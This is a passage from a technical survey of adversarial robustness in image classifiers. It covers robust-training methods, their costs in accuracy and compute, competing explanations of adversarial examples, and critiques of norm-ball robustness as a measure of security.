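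A network could score about as well as people and still classify images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that each led two robust ImageNet classifiers to favour different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The test partly guarantees this, because whenever one classifier in a pair matches a person's choice, the other must miss. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to create the images, are more informative. Those models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

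### Progress after the scaling study

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. A modified version, MeanSparse, had appeared to beat it with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered this to 73.1%, below the original network's 73.7%.

Wu and colleagues' transformer did better, with 75.0%, though it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. Most of its gain came from size and longer training. After 2,000 passes through the data, a smaller version scored 71.3%, slightly above the 70.7% of a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. Training the smaller version three times as long raised its score to 72.5%. The larger version scored 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues had also switched to a new optimiser, but it raised a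 WideResNet's score only from 67.3% to 67.4%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training often report a network's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's clean accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference between the two for 186 robust models from RobustBench.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Average gap to the best ordinary classifier | Average gap to a similar architecture |
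|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |

The last column better shows how much accuracy is lost to robust training, because the best ordinary classifiers also differ from the robust ones in design. About half of its comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

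The gap in clean accuracy is smaller for the best recent CIFAR-10 networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.7% clean accuracy, less than two points below the 95.3% that Bunzel uses for some large WideResNets. But it trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, which the ordinary network did not have, so the comparison probably understates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compares the same transformers with and without adversarial training and reports a loss of about 10 points.

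### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1.

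A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y, which moves the mean to −0.03y and makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

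No cleverer classifier can escape. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 19, or 19%. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels the clean input correctly must mislabel the attacked one.

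The argument that accuracy and robustness must trade off assumes that an attacker can make one class look like another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this premise on real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the L∞ norm, while an ε of 8/255 is only 0.031. A classifier that labelled every input by its nearest image in the dataset would resist any change below about 0.105 to those images. Since a classifier can therefore be both perfectly accurate and robust on these images, Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods.

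However, that classifier has to know the test images in advance, so it doesn't show that a network could learn it from the training images. The distance between photographs may also be misleading. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 could make people see a different object, although the nearest photograph of another class is much further away. At least some of the loss of clean accuracy seems avoidable, because clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen since 2018.

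### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) developed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divided a network's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of the decision boundary, so an attack can change the predicted label. By RobustBench's figures, Mądry and colleagues' network has 12.9% natural error and 43.1% boundary error. TRADES raised natural error to 15.1% and cut boundary error to 31.8%.

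Its loss has one term for each part:

J(θ, x, y) + β × [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x, θ) ‖ p(x + δ, θ)) ]

The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the prediction within the perturbation budget. In the original experiments, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

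TRADES penalises the same divergence as VAT, but it uses several steps of PGD to search for an L∞ perturbation, where VAT uses power iteration to search for an L2 one. TRADES is designed to resist attack, while VAT is mainly meant to reduce clean error. Both predictions can change during the weight update in TRADES, but VAT holds the clean one fixed.

Putting more weight on the second term does not always increase robustness. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with generated images, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%.

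Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. On RobustBench, a combination called MixedNUTS has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 in the earlier table.

### Adversarial training that raises clean accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet. Like Xie and Yuille's mixed training, AdvProp sends clean and attacked images through separate batch normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. At test time, the network drops the normalisation layers for attacked images.

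AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The method is designed to improve clean accuracy rather than resistance to attack, so the resulting network is not robust in the usual sense.

*RobustART* (2021) reports that mixing in attacked images with a tiny budget of 0.5/255 raised clean accuracy for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, another family of networks that work on patches, but lowered it for convolutional networks. Transformers and MLP-Mixers normally don't use batch normalisation, so shared batch statistics could explain the difference, but the architectures differ in many other ways.

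### The cost in computation

Training with k PGD steps takes k + 1 gradient computations per update, but the attack steps take less compute than the weight update because they do not need the gradient with respect to the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reduced the computation needed by using each backward pass to get gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The program updates the perturbation and the network together, repeating this several times on the same batch. It makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. On RobustBench, the method has 41.5% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 44.0% for PGD training.

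Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to one-step attacks in *Fast is better than free*. Their training attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step slightly longer than ε and clips the result to stay within the budget. With this attack and some general methods for faster training, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes. The network was about 45% accurate under PGD, and RobustBench lists the method at 43.2%.

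Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter ImageNet network mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller transformer, starting with images at half the height and width reduced computation by about 75%. Accuracy under a 20-step attack fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

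One-step training can still collapse through catastrophic overfitting, which is much more sudden than robust overfitting. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. A three-step attack did not reveal a collapse, and the accuracy it measured rose to 86%.

Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights. When the current weights collapsed, the averaged ones kept 44–46% accuracy under the ten-step attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does little to restore robust accuracy. This helps explain why a collapsed network doesn't recover, but it is a weaker explanation of why the collapse begins.

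Pan's remedy is to test the network against a ten-step attack after each pass through the data and, if robustness has dropped sharply, replace the weights with their running average. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none did with them. A ResNet-18 trained with the resets reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.5% for the best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without added images. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored slightly higher than the multi-step training it was compared with, using about half the computation. The resets don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

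## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable, but it does not explain why ordinary training leaves them so vulnerable. Researchers have not agreed on a cause. They have proposed the near-linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional data, fragile patterns that help predict the label, and the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions. Experiments on image networks most directly support the explanation based on fragile but useful patterns, although adversarial examples can also arise without them.

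### Is linearity enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to many pixels add up in a nearly linear network. Tanay and Griffin (2016) replied in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score on the clean image also grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of the attack's effect to that score stays constant.

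Researchers tested whether having more pixels makes an attack harder to see by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many pixels did not make the attack harder to see. But enlarging a digit adds almost no new detail, so the test does not show what happens when images contain more independent information.

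Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100-by-100 images whose left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

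Near-linearity helps explain why a single gradient step so often works, but attacks also succeed where the loss is far from linear. Tramèr and colleagues found sharp curves in the loss of a network trained on one-step attacks, and attacks with repeated steps still fooled it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the linear explanation does not easily account for PGD's advantage over FGSM.

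### Boundary tilting

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture them as lying near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. A decision boundary can separate the classes correctly on this surface and still tilt so far toward it that the boundary passes very close to the images. Tanay and Griffin called this boundary tilting.

Suppose each input has two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second, x₂, is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical input. Another classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. The two classifiers agree on practically every input, because 100x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But an attacker can change the second classifier's label by moving x₂ by just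 over 0.01, so its boundary is about 100 times closer.

The tilt barely reduces accuracy because the data vary very little in the direction of the attack. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if one direction has a millionth of the variance of another, tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° can change the label of only 0.2% of normally distributed data. They attributed the strongest tilts to overfitting. A support vector machine with little regularisation uses low-variance directions to fit a few more training examples, while strong regularisation moves its boundary towards the one halfway between the two class averages.

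Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress that many directions lead away from a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. A network can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary, which would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data manifold.

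Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause in deep networks, though. Carmon and colleagues' network was still completely vulnerable after ordinary training with 500,000 extra images. Tilting also can't explain adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples in artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to say which sphere it came from. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors when tested on 20 million more.

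They then ran PGD, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its correct label could not change. Although errors were extremely rare, almost every point on the inner sphere was close to one. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.045 when n = 500. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. When n = 500, the cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, far from most points.

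A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to prove a limit that holds for any classifier of the spheres. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly:

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires lowering the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. The 60 trained networks came close to this limit, although they ranged from networks with one hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters.

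On the spheres, then, an attack exploits ordinary errors, and a network can become much more robust only by making fewer of them. One simple network reached perfect accuracy with unlimited training data, and it had no adversarial examples.

Real images don't show such a tight link between error rate and robustness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. MNIST's geometry therefore allows much more robustness at that error rate than the network achieved. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is further evidence against a tight link, because it makes networks more robust while usually increasing their errors on clean images.

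### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, extends this kind of argument to inputs in a unit hypercube, where every pixel lies between 0 and 1. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the result implies that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, even for perfect classifiers, if the probability density of each class has an upper bound.

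The guarantee depends heavily on the bound on density. If a class's density never exceeds 10, its images must spread over at least a tenth of the cube. Photographs of cats fill far less than that, because almost every point in the cube looks like random noise. If a class is confined to a thin surface, its density there is enormous or infinite, and the guarantee becomes very weak or disappears.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection. In high dimensions, most of the points in a region lie near its edge, but natural images could all lie near the centre. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* also cites a proof about images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. Every classifier of such images has adversarial examples, even though the images can lie on a low-dimensional surface. How well the proof applies to real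 photographs depends on how closely they resemble such generated images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Non-robust features

Adversarial examples could instead arise because networks learn patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain such patterns. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network uses them as readily as it uses ears or tails.

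In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are of this kind.

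To test whether such features matter in real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer for a training image x.
2. Pick another training image at random, without regard to the label of x.
3. Change the second image's pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same outputs as x.
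4. Give the altered image the label of x, and repeat for the whole training set.

The new images keep the features that the robust network uses. Any other features come from the randomly chosen images, so they should not predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues then used ordinary training, without attacks, to train a new network on these images. It had good accuracy on the original test images and kept a substantial part of that accuracy under attack. When they built the dataset from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network from the right data, although building those data required a robust network.

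### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Their second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images:

1. Choose a wrong label t for each training image.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as t.
3. Label the perturbed image t, so that a dog that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with correct labels.

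They chose t at random in one version and based only on the true class in the other, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
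| Perturbed, wrong label fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed labels give the more convincing result. A network that learned from the visible objects would call dogs "cats" and get almost every test image wrong. This network reached 43.7% accuracy on ten classes, so it learned a lot from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs.

This also suggests why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-label dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

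### The debate over features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that leakage happens with random labels, but pointed out that the fixed-label version guards against it because its robust features point to the wrong class.

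Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn to classify correctly from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong, so learning from a network's errors doesn't require adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such errors can carry real information. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. In the fixed-label experiment, the network can learn the correct rule only from the perturbation, because the wrong label depends only on the true class.

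The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that appear to contain no useful features. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

(target network's loss for the wrong label) + (average loss of ten other networks for the correct label)

The first term makes the target network misclassify the input, while the second keeps the other networks' predictions correct. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled its target 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time.

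Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In the table, "shifted label" means the wrong label used for that class in training.

| Perturbations in the training data | Clean images given the correct label | Clean images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

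With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the visible objects and almost nothing from the perturbations. With PGD, it learned from both.

Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples for data with no obvious fragile pattern. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist very large perturbations on this data. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all of the 10,000 noisy labels, perturbations of ε = 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so overfitting to the wrong labels caused the vulnerability.

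Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant only that fixing other faults would not remove all adversarial examples, not that every one comes from useful features. They also noted that perturbations without useful features failed to transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that do not, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs".

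The definition of a non-robust feature is still weak. Nakkiran objected that every dataset has such features, because one can make a robust feature non-robust by changing its values only at points just outside the data. It is also unclear what non-robust features look like in photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

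### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images that look like nothing to a person. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

They measured the dimension of these samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is:

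(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the natural images. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

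Salvatore and colleagues argued that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a short step can carry a dog into the "cat" set. They illustrated this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For large ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 when d was small to about 50 when d was 3,072.

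The formula also shows that high dimension alone is not enough to bring the ellipsoid close. If d is 3,072 but R is only 1, the squared distance is about 467, so a small ellipsoid with full dimension is almost as far away as a flat one. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times as long as the longest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid illustrates a trend but does not explain the tiny perturbations that fool real networks.

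Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were further from random noise. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, was about 250. Most samples still looked like noise, but those from a few classes with especially low ratios were recognisable as animals. One network's samples for "deer" had a ratio of 80.

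### Does high dimension cause fragility?

These correlations don't establish that high dimension makes a network fragile, because the researchers didn't lower the dimension directly and then measure robustness. The networks differed mainly in their training to resist attack, which could have changed both dimension and robustness.

The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise makes it predict "cat" with high confidence, the final samples will be almost identical to the noise, and their participation ratio will be nearly as high. A high measured dimension may then be a result of fragility rather than its cause.

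Robustness can also improve a lot without a large drop in dimension. One network in the study had 43.2% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack the networks.

### Superposition

Superposition is a possible cause inside the network. A layer with d units has room for only d perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than d concepts if it lets their directions overlap slightly. This works well when few concepts are present at once. If a concept has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, and the directions have length 1, the network reads its strength as:

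aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other concepts i

When concepts overlap, activating one also adds a little to the others, and the sum of these additions to a concept is called interference. Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "cat", but activating all of them by that amount adds 0.5. Natural images rarely activate them all together, but an attacker can search for a perturbation that does.

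Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they could not show that it caused the vulnerability. They could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition.

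In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) compared attacks with a formula for the best attack. They trained small networks to pass inputs through a narrow layer and then identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. PGD's perturbations closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

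The same experiments suggest that attacks also transfer because networks arrange the classes similarly. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent and different training runs arranged the classes differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

The evidence from image networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's effect on the other classes' scores. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in that layer but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-unit network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images. Overlap in the final layer is therefore a weak predictor of an attack's effects when that layer has a unit for each class, although superposition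 in earlier layers might still matter. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. A dataset can contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and a network can store them in overlapping directions. Its decision boundary will then lie close to many images, so small changes to many pixels can add up and move an image across it. Nakkiran's results show that overfitting can create further adversarial examples in the same network.

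The explanations disagree about what would make networks robust. If ordinary test errors were the main cause, as on the spheres, more accurate networks should also be more robust. But ordinary networks have become very accurate on CIFAR-10 and still have almost no robust accuracy. If the main cause were tilting due to overfitting, stronger regularisation should help. If it were superposition, stronger regularisation could hurt, because weight decay may squeeze a network's concepts into fewer dimensions. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, stronger weight decay made overlap between classes a better predictor of an attack's effects, but this result concerns the form of the attack, not how often it succeeds.

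The non-robust features and superposition explanations also differ on what makes a pattern fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the images fixed and reduce superposition throughout a full-sized network. A sharp rise in robust accuracy without adversarial training would show that the network's way of storing patterns is a major cause, while little change would make the patterns themselves the more likely cause.

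## What does robust accuracy measure?

Robust accuracy is the fraction of images that a network classifies correctly under every change that keeps the image within a distance ε of the original, a region called a norm ball. Researchers have used it as evidence of security, human-like vision and safety more generally, but it is an incomplete measure of each. Real attackers rarely have to stay inside the ball, and a large enough ball contains images that show a different object. Still, a network that fails this test will probably also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions, and training for robust accuracy brings networks somewhat closer to human vision.

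### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the security argument. Well over fifty papers had used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. The attackers they did find had much more freedom:

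- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want to see the fight and will put up with cropping or a wide border.
- A spammer can build an image from scratch to carry an advertisement, so there is no original to stay close to. A malware author can likewise write any program that still does its job.
- A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious.
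- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its face-recognition system anything at all.

Many papers used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

The usual norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by changing only background pixels, which left the digits readable. The changes were far outside the network's perturbation budget, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across a digit also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no access to its weights.

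One simple attack is to submit unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier because it raises the error rate on unmodified images.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. An attacker can find FGSM examples easily and predictably, even though they take up no volume in the space of possible images. He suggested choosing a network for the mix of ordinary and attacked inputs it is likely to receive. If a share p of the inputs come from an attacker, then:

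expected accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 percentage points and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 42.3 points. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs. The threshold would be lower if mistakes on attacked images did more harm than other mistakes.

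### The norm ball as a minimum test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that norm-ball attacks do not match real threats well, but argue that a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Someone who is free to crop or redraw an image can usually make tiny changes as well. The norm ball also gives researchers exact rules, so they can show that a claim of robustness is false. Croce and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient.

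The reply is convincing when the attacker controls the exact pixels. It is weaker when the adversarial image has to be printed and photographed, which destroyed many of the perturbations in the 2016 experiments. The reply also gives no reason to trust a network that passes the test, as the background attack on MNIST showed.

The norm ball leaves out some inputs that cause errors, such as repeating patterns that mislead depth estimation. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras by matching points between the two images. Stripes look alike, so the software can match a stripe to the wrong one and calculate the wrong distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception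 system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking.

A network could score well on tiny pixel changes and still be vulnerable to a plainly visible repeated pattern. This weakness affected conventional algorithms as well as AI models, and regularly spaced objects such as fences can cause the same error with no attacker involved. The researchers changed how the systems handle repeated patterns, instead of just adding more striped images to the training data.

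### When the true label changes inside the ball

A robustness score assumes that no allowed change alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption by looking for the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. In their invariance attack, the altered image x′ meets three conditions:

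- x′ is within ε of the original image x.
- People give x′ a different label from x.
- The network gives x′ the same label as x.

To make such images automatically, they took an MNIST digit and searched the dataset for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the first digit's pixel values to match the second's as closely as the perturbation limit allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

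| L∞ budget | Success of automatic attack | Success of hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At ε = 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used, people therefore saw a different digit in about a fifth of the automatically altered images. On those 21 images, an ordinary network gave the new label seven times (33%), while a PGD-trained network never did. The sample is small, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

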